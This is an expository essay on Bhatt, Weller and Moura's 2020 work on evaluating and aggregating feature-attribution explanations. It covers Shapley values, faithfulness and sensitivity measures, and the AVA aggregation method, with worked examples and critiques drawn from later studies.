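# Umang Bhatt on evaluating and aggregating feature-attribution explanations

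## Feature attributions and the problem of choosing between them

A feature attribution is a list of numbers giving each input feature's contribution to a machine-learning model's output for one particular input. For a bank model's repayment score for a loan applicant, an attribution might assign +0.3 to income, −0.2 to existing debt and almost nothing to age. Procedures that produce these lists are called attribution methods, and Sarpong and Commey (2026) count dozens from the past decade in their survey of the field, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. The methods often give different attributions for the same prediction, and there is usually no known correct list to check them against.

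In *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, Umang Bhatt, Adrian Weller and José Moura (2020) addressed that problem by proposing three measures for judging attributions (faithfulness, sensitivity and complexity) and several ways of combining attributions into one. Bhatt and Weller were then at Cambridge and Moura at Carnegie Mellon. Bhatt is now an Assistant Professor at Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity and a Fellow of King's College, Cambridge, according to the college's page *Umang Bhatt*.

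### What practitioners do with attributions

Shortly before, Bhatt had been first author of *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019), an interview study of how organisations use explanations of their models. It covered about fifty people at about thirty organisations. Some twenty were data scientists in technology and finance whose teams had no explanation tools, and the interviewers asked what they would want from such tools. The other thirty or so, at companies, universities and non-profits, described what their organisations had already tried or deployed. Feature attribution was by far the most common technique in this second group. The people who read the attributions were mostly the engineers who had built the model, and they used them to find faults and to check the model before release. People affected by the model's decisions rarely saw an attribution.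 Most of the organisations with experience of explanations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for AI, so the sample leans towards organisations already interested in the subject.

One firm in the study helps lenders explain credit-risk models. Before a model goes live, risk analysts check its attributions to see whether it relies on the features a person would. The firm converts the attributions into percentages, such as "55% of the decision was decided by your age". It hoped to show these to applicants eventually, but had not yet done so. Another organisation had built a detector for smiling drivers, and its attributions fell on the mouth, as the engineers expected. But the attributions for a second model, meant to detect raised cheeks, also fell on the mouth, because raised cheeks and smiles occurred together in the training data.

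The organisations had no common standard for judging attributions. Teams working on loans, insurance and malicious reviews checked completeness, meaning that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its output at some reference input. A team working on cash distribution used sensitivity, and the smile-detection team used faithfulness. The interviewers found that most organisations treated the judgement of domain experts as the ground truth. The credit-risk firm, for instance, found fault with LIME because its attributions clashed with human intuition. This standard is awkward for debugging, because if a model has learned to rely on something no expert would use, experts will think an accurate attribution is wrong and see no problem with a method that hides the fault.

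### Baselines and Shapley values

Determining what a feature contributed requires determining what the model would have output without it. Most models cannot run with an input missing, so the user replaces it with a reference value called the baseline. Common choices are zero and the feature's average over the training data. In their 2020 paper, Bhatt and colleagues mention two other suggestions from the literature, which are to choose a baseline at which the model's output is close to zero or to use a generative model to supply plausible replacement values.

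The choice of baseline changes the attribution because it changes what the input is compared with. A zero baseline compares the loan applicant with someone aged zero who earns nothing, while an average baseline compares her with a typical customer. Sarpong and Commey give a small example in which two baselines lead to different but correctly calculated attributions, using the model $f = x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), each feature gets one half. With the baseline (1, 0), $x_2$ gets everything because it is the only feature that has changed.

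Once there is a baseline, a rule has to divide the change in output among the features. The best-known rule comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of a joint venture among its players. Here the players are the features. For any set $S$ of features, let $v(S)$ be the model's output when the features in $S$ have their actual values and all others sit at the baseline. Now let the features join one at a time, in some order, and note how much the output changes as each one joins. A feature's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

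$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where $N$ is the set of all $d$ features. The fraction is the probability that, in a random order, exactly the members of $S$ come before feature $i$.

For the model $f = \max(x_1, x_2) + 0.2\,x_3$, the output is 1.2 at the input (1, 1, 1) and 0 at the all-zero baseline, so the Shapley values must sum to 1.2. Each value is a feature's average contribution over the six orders in which the three features can be switched from 0 to 1. In three of those orders, $x_1$ comes before $x_2$, so $x_1$ raises the maximum from 0 to 1 and $x_2$ adds nothing. In the other three, $x_2$ adds 1 and $x_1$ adds nothing, so each averages 0.5. Feature $x_3$ always adds 0.2, which makes the Shapley values (0.5, 0.5, 0.2).

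Removing $x_1$ from the full input leaves the output unchanged at $\max(0, 1) + 0.2 = 1.2$. Removing only $x_2$ also changes nothing, while removing only $x_3$ lowers the output by 0.2. Measuring contributions by removing one feature at a time therefore gives (0, 0, 0.2), which suggests that only $x_3$ matters. Adding each feature on its own to the baseline gives (1, 1, 0.2). Both measurements are useful. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two medical tests, either of which is enough for a diagnosis. The first test's contribution is 0 if a doctor wants to know whether it was necessary, and 1 if the doctor wants to know whether it would have been sufficient. The Shapley value of 0.5 averages over both situations, so it doesn't exactly match either answer.

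A uniqueness theorem supports the Shapley value. Shapley's average is the only way to divide a payoff so that the shares add up to the total, interchangeable players get equal shares, a player who never changes the payoff gets nothing, and the shares in a sum of two games are the sums of the shares in each. The theorem determines how to divide the payoff once someone has chosen $v$, but not which baseline to use. A user who wants to know the effect of removing single features has no reason to accept the average.

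Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computation. With $d$ features there are $2^d$ sets to evaluate, so explaining one prediction with seventeen features takes 131,072 runs of the model. Sarpong and Commey consider exact computation generally infeasible beyond about twenty features, so in practice people approximate the values.

### The six methods

Bhatt and colleagues compare six attribution methods, two of which, SHAP and Shapley Sampling, approximate Shapley values. The version of SHAP they use runs the model on many inputs with different sets of features switched to the baseline, then fits a weighted linear regression whose coefficients are the attributions. Shapley Sampling adds the features one at a time in random orders and averages the change in output when each feature is added.

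The other four work from inside the network. Gradient saliency takes the derivative of the output with respect to each feature, which is the rate at which the output changes when that feature moves a tiny amount. Gradient\*Input multiplies this derivative by the feature's value. Integrated Gradients averages the derivative along the straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$ and multiplies by the distance the feature has travelled:

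$$\phi_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)\,d\alpha$$

DeepLIFT takes the difference between the network's output for the input and its output for the baseline, and passes that difference back layer by layer until every feature has a share.

These procedures do not all measure the same quantity. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, like exact Shapley values, produce attributions that sum to the change in the model's output from the baseline. A plain gradient is the rate at which the output changes with a feature, so recording income in thousands of pounds instead of pounds makes its gradient a thousand times larger.

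A slight change to the worked example makes the methods disagree. Let the input be (1, 0.9, 1), so that $x_1$ is now a little larger than $x_2$. The output is still 1.2. Along the line from zero to this input, $x_1$ is always the larger of the two, so the derivative with respect to $x_2$ is zero and Integrated Gradients yields (1, 0, 0.2). The Shapley values are (0.55, 0.45, 0.2), because in half the orders $x_2$ joins before $x_1$ and adds 0.9. Both sets of attributions sum to 1.2, but $x_2$ is irrelevant according to Integrated Gradients and nearly as important as $x_1$ according to the Shapley values.

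Such disagreement is also common on real data. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two methods' attributions for the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the methods put the features in the same order.

### The 2020 paper and its experiments

An engineer with six lists and no correct answer could test them with people, or build an artificial task in which the relevant features are known in advance. Researchers had done both by 2020. Bhatt and colleagues wanted numerical criteria that apply to an ordinary model and don't require a correct answer. They also wanted to combine the scored attributions into an aggregate that does at least as well on a chosen criterion as any of them. The attributions being combined may come from different methods applied to one input, or from one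 method applied to several similar inputs.

Bhatt and his coauthors draw their criteria partly from the philosophy of science. For sensitivity, they cite Peter Lipton's *Inference to the Best Explanation*, which they read as saying that explanations should vary in proportion to changes in the thing explained. For faithfulness, they cite David-Hillel Ruben's *Explaining Explanation* on the importance of capturing what is relevant. For complexity, they cite an article by Robert Batterman and Collin Rice on minimal models, which contain only relevant and representative features. The paper gives each of these works about a sentence. The works provide reasons for wanting each property, but not the formulas.

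The formulas for two of the criteria had precedents in machine learning. David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola had formalised sensitivity in 2018 under the name "stability", and Chih-Kuan Yeh and colleagues had defined versions of both faithfulness and sensitivity in 2019. For complexity, the paper lists only loosely related work.

The appendix collects many further criteria, which suggests that the field lacked agreement more than it lacked tests. A deletion test measures how far the model's confidence in its prediction falls when the features with the largest attributions are set to the baseline. A retraining test measures how much accuracy is lost when those features are removed throughout the dataset and a new model is trained on what remains. A simpler criterion is that a method return the same attribution when run twice on the same input, which methods that sample at random can fail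 to do. Bhatt and colleagues leave out criteria that presuppose correct attributions, as well as tests on human readers.

Their own experiments use four standard datasets.

| Dataset | Task | Model | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | predict from census data whether a person earns over $50,000 | multilayer perceptron | 82% |
| Iris | identify a flower's species from four measurements | multilayer perceptron | 96% |
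| MIMIC-III | predict sepsis from seventeen features of intensive-care patients | multilayer perceptron | 91% |
| MNIST | recognise handwritten digits | convolutional network | 90% |

A multilayer perceptron is a network of fully connected layers, and a convolutional network is the usual design for images. None of these models is demanding by the standards of 2020, and two are rather weak. About three quarters of the people in Adult earn less than the threshold, so always guessing "less" would come within a few points of 82%, and convolutional networks routinely exceed 99% on MNIST. Low accuracy does not invalidate the comparison, because an attribution describes whatever model it is computed from, but it makes it harder to know whether the same ranking of methods would hold for a model that someone would deploy.

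Bhatt and colleagues use the three tabular datasets for their numerical comparisons and MNIST for a single illustration of complexity. They try both zero and the training average as baselines when measuring faithfulness. They rescale each attribution to length one before combining them, because otherwise a method with large raw values would dominate the result.

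## Faithfulness and how it is measured

An attribution is faithful to a model if its scores match how the model uses the features. Bhatt and colleagues test this by setting several features to a baseline at once. The model's output should fall more for groups of features whose attributions have a larger sum.

Later authors call this test faithfulness correlation. It scores one attribution for one input. The user picks a baseline $x'$ and a subset size $k$, then draws many random subsets of exactly $k$ features. For each subset $S$, the user adds up the attributions of its features, sets those features to the baseline, leaves the rest alone and records how far the output falls. The score is the Pearson correlation between the totals and the falls:

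$$\mu_F=\operatorname*{corr}_{|S|=k}\Bigl(\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i,\;\; f(x)-f(x_{S\to x'})\Bigr)$$

where $x_{S\to x'}$ is the input with the features in $S$ at their baseline values. A score of 1 means that the points lie exactly on a rising line, and −1 that they lie on a falling one. Seventeen features have 19,448 subsets of size ten, so in practice the user samples, and Bhatt and colleagues warn that a sample may give an inaccurate estimate.

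### What the correlation can hide

A perfect score doesn't guarantee that the attributions have the right size, or even the right sign. An example that is not in the paper is the model $f = 3x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3$ at the input (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zero. The right attribution is (3, 2, 1), which scores 1. But (0.5, −0.5, −1.5) also scores 1, although its negative entries wrongly imply that $x_2$ and $x_3$ lower the output. The second list is the first with 2.5 subtracted from every entry. Since every subset has the same number of features, the subtraction lowers every subset's total by the same amount, which leaves the correlation unchanged. Multiplying every entry by the same positive number also leaves it unchanged.

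Mixing subset sizes can detect the shift, but not rescaling. Over all six subsets of one or two features, the correct attribution still scores 1 and the shifted one drops to 0.38.

Infidelity, the measure that Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, catches both errors. It is the average squared gap between the change that the attribution predicts and the change that occurs:

$$\text{INFD}=\mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^{\top}I-[f(x)-f(x-I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

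Here $I$ is a random perturbation subtracted from the input, and lower is better. If each perturbation sets one feature to zero, the right attribution gets 0, the shifted one 6.25 and a doubled one, (6, 4, 2), about 4.67. The formula multiplies each attribution by the change in its feature, so it treats attributions as rates per unit. For example, at $x_1 = 2$ the term $3x_1$ contributes 6 to the output, but the attribution with zero infidelity is 3. A user has to convert contributions into rates before comparing methods this way. Correlation is less sensitive to overall scale, which helps when some methods produce contributions and others produce gradients.

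The second calculation uses the model $f = \max(x_1, x_2) + 0.2\,x_3$, whose Shapley values at (1, 1, 1) are (0.5, 0.5, 0.2). With subsets of one feature, only removing $x_3$ lowers the output. The features with larger attributions have smaller effects, so the Shapley values score −1. With subsets of two, removing $x_1$ and $x_2$ lowers the output by 1, and removing either other pair lowers it by 0.2. The pair with the largest total attribution now has the largest effect, so the same Shapley values score +1.

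The attribution (0, 0, 0.2), which comes from removing one feature at a time, gets the opposite scores, +1 with subsets of one and −1 with subsets of two. An engineer comparing these two attributions could therefore make either one score higher by choosing $k$. The scores reverse because $x_1$ and $x_2$ interact. In a purely additive model like the first example, the right attribution scores 1 at every subset size for which the correlation is defined.

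### The 2020 scores

Bhatt and colleagues report the following averages. In each cell the first number uses the zero baseline and the second uses the training average.

| Method | Adult, subsets of 2 | Iris, subsets of 2 | MIMIC-III, subsets of 10 | MIMIC-III, subsets of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.62, 0.60 | 0.67, 0.68 | 0.31, 0.36 | 0.37, 0.47 |
| Shapley Sampling | 0.46, 0.27 | 0.32, 0.36 | 0.59, 0.58 | 0.38, 0.45 |
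| Gradient saliency | 0.30, 0.53 | 0.14, 0.16 | 0.37, 0.41 | 0.28, 0.63 |
| Gradient\*Input | 0.38, 0.39 | 0.27, 0.30 | 0.54, 0.48 | 0.59, 0.43 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.47, 0.33 | 0.60, 0.57 | 0.66, 0.51 | 0.68, 0.51 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.58, 0.43 | 0.46, 0.48 | 0.84, 0.54 | 0.43, 0.45 |

SHAP scores highest on Adult and Iris with both baselines, and the paper concludes that it is the most faithful method for smaller datasets. This is somewhat expected, because SHAP's regression uses inputs with some features set to the baseline, and faithfulness correlation tests attributions on the same kind of input.

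On MIMIC-III, a different method leads in each of the four settings: DeepLIFT, Shapley Sampling, Integrated Gradients and gradient saliency. SHAP comes last with subsets of ten. With the zero baseline, DeepLIFT falls from 0.84 to 0.43 when the subset size goes from 10 to 20. At size 20, gradient saliency is the worst of the six methods with the zero baseline and the best with the average one. The table has no error bars, so it is hard to tell which of the smaller gaps are real, but swings of this size are large enough to change which method someone would choose.

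The subset size of 20 is larger than the number of features in the MIMIC-III model, which the paper describes as having seventeen. The paper does not explain the discrepancy. Encoding each category as several columns often makes a model's input longer than its list of features, but the paper calls these features real-valued.

The paper also says that faithfulness rises with subset size until the subset is large enough to contain all the informative features. MIMIC-III is the only dataset in the table with two subset sizes. From the smaller to the larger, five of the twelve scores rise, six fall and one stays the same.

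It is also unclear whether the reported scores measure faithfulness as defined. The definition correlates the fall in output with the summed attributions across many subsets of one input's features. The experiment, as described, correlates the outputs of "each modified test point" with the average attribution in the subset. Using an average instead of a sum makes no difference when $k$ is fixed. Using the output instead of the fall reverses the sign, which Bhatt and his co-authors presumably corrected. But if they pooled different test points in one correlation, the score would also reflect differences between those points' original outputs, which the definition excludes.

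### Inputs unlike the training data

Setting features to a baseline often produces an input unlike any in the model's training data. No intensive-care patient has a heart rate of zero and a normal temperature. The model's output for such a patient depends on how it extrapolates, so a large fall in the output may result from the unrealistic input and have little to do with the importance of heart rate. Sarpong and Commey list these inputs among the common causes of failure in attribution methods.

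Suppose that two features are always equal in the training data. The models $f = x_1$ and $g = 6x_1 - 5x_2$ then give identical outputs on every training case. But at (1, 1), setting $x_1$ to zero lowers $f$ by 1 and $g$ by 6, and setting $x_2$ to zero doesn't change $f$ but raises $g$ by 5. Whether this difference matters depends on why someone wants the attribution. An engineer worried about unusual inputs should care, because a customer whose two features differ will get very different outputs from the two models. The difference is an artefact for someone who wants to know which information drives the predictions on ordinary customers.

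The most direct reply to the objection is to use more realistic replacements, such as values from the training data or from a generative model. Sarpong and Commey also describe a conditional version, which averages the output over the cases that match the features left in place. This avoids impossible inputs, but the averages are hard to estimate when there are many features. It also changes the answer. In the example, $x_2$ determines $x_1$, so removing $x_1$ alone would have no effect on the output of $f$, even though $f$ uses only $x_1$.

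The test by Hooker and colleagues, which Bhatt's appendix includes, addresses this problem by retraining the model on data that contains the replaced values, so they are no longer outside the training distribution. But the test then measures the new model's accuracy, not the original's. A model retrained without $x_1$ would use $x_2$ and lose no accuracy, whether or not the original relied on $x_1$.

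A defender of the baseline test could also argue that SHAP and Integrated Gradients define their attributions relative to a baseline, so testing them against that baseline judges them by their own definitions. I find this a convincing reason to use the test as a check on whether a method's attributions have been calculated correctly.

It cannot expose a fault that comes from the baseline itself.

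### Tests of the measure

Since there is usually no correct attribution to compare with, researchers have mostly tested faithfulness measures for consistency. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) borrowed its checks from the study of psychological tests. For one image model, Tomsett and colleagues checked whether a measure ranked attribution methods the same way from image to image, whether its scores for different methods moved together, and whether measures of the same property agreed. They found the measures unreliable and advised developers against trusting any single one. They could not tell how much the model, the attribution methods and the measures each contributed to this result. Their study also predates faithfulness correlation.

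Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, tested faithfulness correlation and nine other measures of attribution quality. Their software, MetaQuantus, adds noise to the input or to the model's weights. If the noise is too slight to change the predicted class, a good measure should give similar scores and rank the attribution methods in the same order. If the noise is strong enough to change the class, the scores should change and get worse. MetaQuantus averages four results of this kind into a number between 0 and 1.

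On ImageNet, a collection of photographs, faithfulness correlation got 0.48, the lowest of the ten. The highest, at 0.70, was pixel-flipping, another faithfulness measure, which replaces pixels in order of their attributions and tracks how quickly the output falls. The clearest difference between the two was in how often an attribution method kept its rank after slight noise:

| Measure | ImageNet, 3 attribution methods | MNIST, 6 attribution methods |
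|---|---|---|
| Random scores (expected) | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.33 to 0.34 | 0.19 |
| Pixel-flipping | 0.71 to 0.72 | 0.29 to 0.30 |

Faithfulness correlation thus kept the ranking about as often as chance would. Sampling probably explains part of this. The measure relies on random subsets, and in this experiment the replacement values were random too, so its scores would vary from run to run even without added noise. An image also has so many pixels that replacing a small subset barely changes the output. Bhatt's tabular models are an easier case because Iris has only four features, and a user can compute the correlation exactly over all six subsets of two. Hedström and colleagues tested only image classifiers and caution that a reliable measure may still measure the wrong thing.

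They also tried faithfulness correlation with twelve combinations of baseline and subset size, and found that its reliability was much the same in all of them. This is compatible with the swings in Bhatt's table, because a measure can be equally noisy at two settings and still rank different methods highest.

More recent work is just as critical. In 2025, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues concluded that current fidelity measures are too unreliable to use in practice. The same year, Azzolin and colleagues questioned whether faithfulness is a sensible goal for models that work on graphs.

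### Why the measures disagree

Noise cannot fully explain why measures disagree, because they can disagree even when computed exactly. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this with a four-feature model whose output is 20. They score three attributions by infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Sufficiency is the fall in output when only the two highest-ranked features remain, and comprehensiveness is the fall when those two are removed.

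| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution ranks first once. The example was built to produce this result, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen. They do happen in practice. On a set of handwritten digits, Hedström and colleagues found that plain gradients ranked first or last of three methods, depending on the faithfulness measure.

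Shanklin and colleagues trace the disagreement to the word "faithful". A faithful explanation must be accurate about the model, but a reader could take a list of numbers as a prediction of how far the output will move, as a ranking, or as a selection of the few features that matter. Each reading needs a different test. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight existing measures in a common form with three parts: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a favourable result, and how to combine the results. In faithfulness correlation, the baseline and the subset size belong to the first part. On this view, choosing them partly determines what the attribution is supposed to mean, and more computing power will not settle the choice.

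This seems right about the reversals in the $\max$ example, where every number is exact. But it doesn't justify a measure whose rankings change under slight noise, and faithfulness correlation on large images also has that problem.

### Reasons for refusing a loan

Shanklin and colleagues apply their argument to American lenders, who must give the principal reasons when they refuse credit. The reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender scored. In 2022, researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for choosing these reasons, and the bank later filed a patent application. The procedure groups related features into factors, such as credit history, and compares the refused applicant with an approved reference profile. It then uses Shapley values to divide the difference in predicted risk among the factors, and the refusal notice lists those with the largest shares.

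The procedure contains no explicit test of faithfulness, but Shanklin and colleagues show that it selects the same notices as a variant of faithfulness correlation. Draw a random group of factors, give them the reference profile's values, and record how far the applicant's risk score falls. Also record what fraction of the factors named in the notice are in the group. For notices of a fixed length, the correlation between these two numbers ranks the notices exactly as their average Shapley values do. Unlike Bhatt's version, this one mixes groups of different sizes. With $m$ factors, a particular group of size $t$ has a probability proportional to

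$$\frac{1}{\binom{m}{t}\,t\,(m-t)}$$

so groups of one factor, and groups of all but one, are the most likely sizes.

Their example shows why that weighting matters. A short credit history and high use of available credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, independently. The Shapley values are therefore 2 each for credit history and credit use, 3 for missed payments and 2.5 for inquiries, so a notice that lists two reasons would name missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either named factor. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

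Bhatt's original measure scores these Shapley values differently depending on the size of the subsets. In this example, the score is −0.75 with subsets of one factor, 0.45 with subsets of two and 0.95 with subsets of three. The one-factor test is the most useful to an applicant looking for one thing to fix, and the bank's attribution fails it.

Subsets of one do not work in every case, however. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so a test that corrects one factor at a time attributes none of the penalty to either. Shanklin and colleagues leave open how to treat interactions, but they say the baseline should be close to the approval threshold, because the notice has to explain why the applicant fell short of it. The bank's procedure allows such a baseline, but its published illustration uses a considerably stronger applicant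 as the baseline, at the favourable 75th percentile on every feature.

The argument about applicants is based on the purposes of the law, and Shanklin and colleagues did not test any notices on borrowers. Hedström and colleagues compared scores only with other scores, and Bhatt and colleagues did not include human readers in their evaluation. So none of these studies shows that an attribution with a higher faithfulness score helps an applicant correct an error or an engineer find a fault.

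## Sensitivity, and explaining a case through its neighbours

Two loan applicants with nearly identical finances and the same score would expect nearly identical reasons for a refusal. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a survey of how researchers define the properties of explanations, points out that people often assume an explanation for one case also applies to similar cases, and can make bad decisions if it doesn't. An unstable method also lets an adversary change the explanation by altering the input imperceptibly. Bhatt and colleagues therefore want attributions to have low sensitivity, meaning they change little between an input and its neighbours.

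### Maximum and average sensitivity

The neighbours of an input $x$ are the data points within some radius $r$ for which the model gives the same output:

$$\mathcal{N}_r=\{z : \rho(x,z)\le r,\; f(z)=f(x)\}$$

Maximum sensitivity is the largest distance between the attribution for $x$ and the attribution for any neighbour. Average sensitivity weights those distances by a probability distribution $P_x$ centred on $x$:

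$$\mu_M=\max_{z\in\mathcal{N}_r} D\bigl(\phi(x),\phi(z)\bigr),\qquad \mu_A=\int_{\mathcal{N}_r} D\bigl(\phi(x),\phi(z)\bigr)\,P_x(z)\,dz$$

In the experiments, $D$ is the straight-line distance between two attributions, and $\rho$ is the largest difference between two inputs in any single feature.

The condition $f(z)=f(x)$ matters because an attribution should change when the output does. It is easy to meet if the output is a class label, but two patients rarely have exactly the same predicted probability of sepsis. Bhatt and colleagues mention only the radius when they describe the experiment in the paper, and they leave the condition out of the formula in the slides for their 2020 conference talk.

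The appendix gives a different formula for average sensitivity, which divides each distance between attributions by the distance between the inputs, so it averages rates of change. Two attributions that are 0.1 apart contribute 0.1 under the main definition, however close the inputs are. Under the appendix's formula, they contribute 1 if the inputs are 0.1 apart and 0.05 if the inputs are 2 apart.

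Neither version measures whether an attribution is correct. A method that gave every applicant the attribution (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), whatever the model, would have a sensitivity of 0, the best possible score. Sensitivity also depends on scale, so dividing all of a method's attributions by ten divides its sensitivity by ten.

Conversely, a correct attribution can be highly sensitive. The model $f=\max(x_1,x_2)$ outputs 1 at both (1, 0.99) and (0.99, 1). Its gradient is (1, 0) at the first input and (0, 1) at the second, and both are correct because only the larger feature affects the output. The inputs differ by 0.01 in each feature, but the gradients are 1.41 apart. With a zero baseline, the Shapley values are (0.505, 0.495) and (0.495, 0.505), only 0.014 apart. They are more stable because they average over the orders in which the features could be added, which partly hides the switch in which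 feature determines the output.

### The least sensitive methods

Bhatt and colleagues report the following sensitivities. In each cell the first number is the maximum and the second the average.

| Method | Adult, radius 2 | Iris, radius 0.2 | MIMIC-III, radius 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.060, 0.054 | 0.310, 0.287 | 0.006, 0.005 |
| Shapley Sampling | 0.191, 0.168 | 0.477, 0.345 | 0.083, 0.081 |
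| Gradient saliency | 0.060, 0.050 | 0.068, 0.066 | 0.028, 0.028 |
| Gradient\*Input | 0.086, 0.071 | 0.298, 0.279 | 0.077, 0.050 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.019, 0.017 | 0.495, 0.462 | 0.019, 0.015 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.074, 0.074 | 0.850, 0.820 | 0.135, 0.111 |

The least sensitive method is Integrated Gradients on Adult, gradient saliency on Iris and SHAP on MIMIC-III. Integrated Gradients is the second most sensitive method on Iris, so its low sensitivity on Adult does not reliably predict its sensitivity on other datasets.

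SHAP and Shapley Sampling both approximate Shapley values, but on MIMIC-III the maximum sensitivity of Shapley Sampling is about fourteen times that of SHAP. Much of this gap is probably random error from sampling feature orders. If so, a user could reduce it by drawing more samples, without changing what the attribution means.

The method with the lowest, and therefore best, sensitivity score sometimes has the worst faithfulness score. Gradient saliency is both the least sensitive and the least faithful method on Iris. SHAP is the least sensitive on MIMIC-III and also the least faithful there when faithfulness is measured with subsets of ten. Three datasets are too few to establish a pattern, and the paper does not comment on this one.

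### Borrowing explanations from similar cases

Bhatt's method for reducing sensitivity, Aggregate Valuation of Antecedents (AVA), explains a new case by averaging the attributions of related training cases. The motivating example is a doctor deciding whether a patient has flu, who looks at heart rate, blood pressure and temperature, but also remembers similar patients and which of these signs mattered for them. The 2020 paper adds the example of a doctor who treated a rare disease over a decade ago, and whose memory of it helps when the current patient's signs are uninformative.

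Bhatt, Ravikumar and Moura introduced AVA in *Towards Aggregating Weighted Feature Attributions* (2019). For each training case, this version estimates the rate at which the model's loss, or error, on the new case would change if that training case counted slightly more in training. This rate is the training case's influence. AVA then selects the $k$ cases with the largest influence, computes an attribution for each with SHAP or Integrated Gradients, and averages the attributions, weighted by influence.

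This recipe has a sign problem. As printed, a positive influence means that giving the training case more weight would increase the loss on the new case, so choosing the largest values would select the training cases that most worsen the model's prediction for this patient. The paper treats all the weights as non-negative, although these derivatives can have either sign, so the experiments may have used absolute values or reversed the sign. Computing the loss also requires the right answer for the new case, which a doctor making a diagnosis doesn't have.

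The 2020 version avoids both problems by using distance. It finds the $k$ training cases nearest to the new one, takes their SHAP attributions and weights each by the inverse of its distance:

$$\phi^{\text{AVA}}(x)=\frac{\sum_{z}\phi(z)/\rho(x,z)}{\sum_{z}1/\rho(x,z)}$$

Suppose one neighbour is at distance 1 with the attribution (0.6, 0.2) and another is at distance 2 with (0, 0.8). Their weights are 1 and 0.5, so the weighted sum is (0.6, 0.6). Dividing by the total weight of 1.5 gives (0.4, 0.4). The formula in the paper multiplies by 1.5 instead, which would give (0.9, 0.9). This is presumably a mistake, since the text says the weights should sum to one.

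The talk slides also stress that AVA takes very little computation. Once the attributions of the training cases are stored, explaining a new case requires only finding its neighbours and taking a weighted average of their attributions.

### Whose Shapley values?

AVA's output is itself a Shapley value explanation (Theorem 5 of the 2020 paper). The proof relies on the linearity of Shapley values, which means that a weighted sum of the neighbours' Shapley values is the Shapley value of the same weighted sum of their games.

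This is correct, but the combined game is built from the neighbours' games, not the new patient's. In the worked example, each neighbour's attributions sum to 0.8, so AVA's do too, even if the new patient's output differs from the baseline by only 0.1. Being the Shapley values of some game also doesn't restrict the attributions, because any list of numbers $a$ meets that condition. If the payoff of a set of features is the sum of their entries in $a$, each feature adds its own entry whenever it joins, so the Shapley values are exactly $a$.

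The 2020 formula uses the new case only to measure distances. It does not use the model's output for that case or require the neighbours to have the same output. If the model predicts sepsis for a patient whose nearest neighbours all fall just on the other side of the boundary, AVA will explain why the model predicted no sepsis for the neighbours. This is hard to accept in a method meant to explain individual predictions, and it matters most for borderline cases, where a doctor is likely to want an explanation.

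The paper also claims that AVA must be less sensitive than SHAP, because the sensitivity of a convex combination of attribution methods is at most the weighted average of their sensitivities. That result assumes fixed weights, but AVA's weights and neighbours change with the input.

A small example shows that the claim can fail. Suppose the model is $f=x_1+x_2$ with a zero baseline, so that the Shapley values are the feature values, and the only training cases are (10, 0) and (0, 10). The inputs (5.1, 4.9) and (4.9, 5.1) both have the output 10, and their Shapley values are 0.28 apart. With one neighbour, AVA explains the first input with (10, 0) and the second with (0, 10), which are 14.1 apart. With two neighbours, AVA happens to reproduce the Shapley values exactly, but if the training set contains two copies of each case, the explanations are again 14.1 apart.

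Smoother weights remove these jumps. In *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021) proposed Smoothed SHAP, which modifies AVA's weighted average to include every case in a reference sample, with weights that fall off exponentially with squared distance. For a model with bounded outputs, they prove a limit on how fast the attribution can change, and the limit tightens as the weighting spreads over a wider neighbourhood. If every case is weighted equally, every input gets the same attribution, the sample average, so sensitivity is zero, as it is for the fixed list (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

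### Tests of AVA

Bhatt and colleagues compare AVA with SHAP on three datasets. The table gives SHAP's score first and AVA's second. Complexity is higher when an attribution spreads its weight more evenly over the features.

| Measure | Adult | Iris | MIMIC-III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average sensitivity | 0.16 ± 0.11, 0.07 ± 0.07 | 0.22 ± 0.25, 0.13 ± 0.18 | 0.47 ± 0.12, 0.31 ± 0.13 |
| Maximum sensitivity | 0.68 ± 0.13, 0.52 ± 0.11 | 1.20 ± 0.36, 1.18 ± 0.28 | 0.83 ± 0.17, 0.72 ± 0.22 |
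| Complexity | 1.94 ± 0.26, 1.93 ± 0.24 | 1.36 ± 0.36, 1.24 ± 0.32 | 2.33 ± 0.23, 2.61 ± 0.29 |

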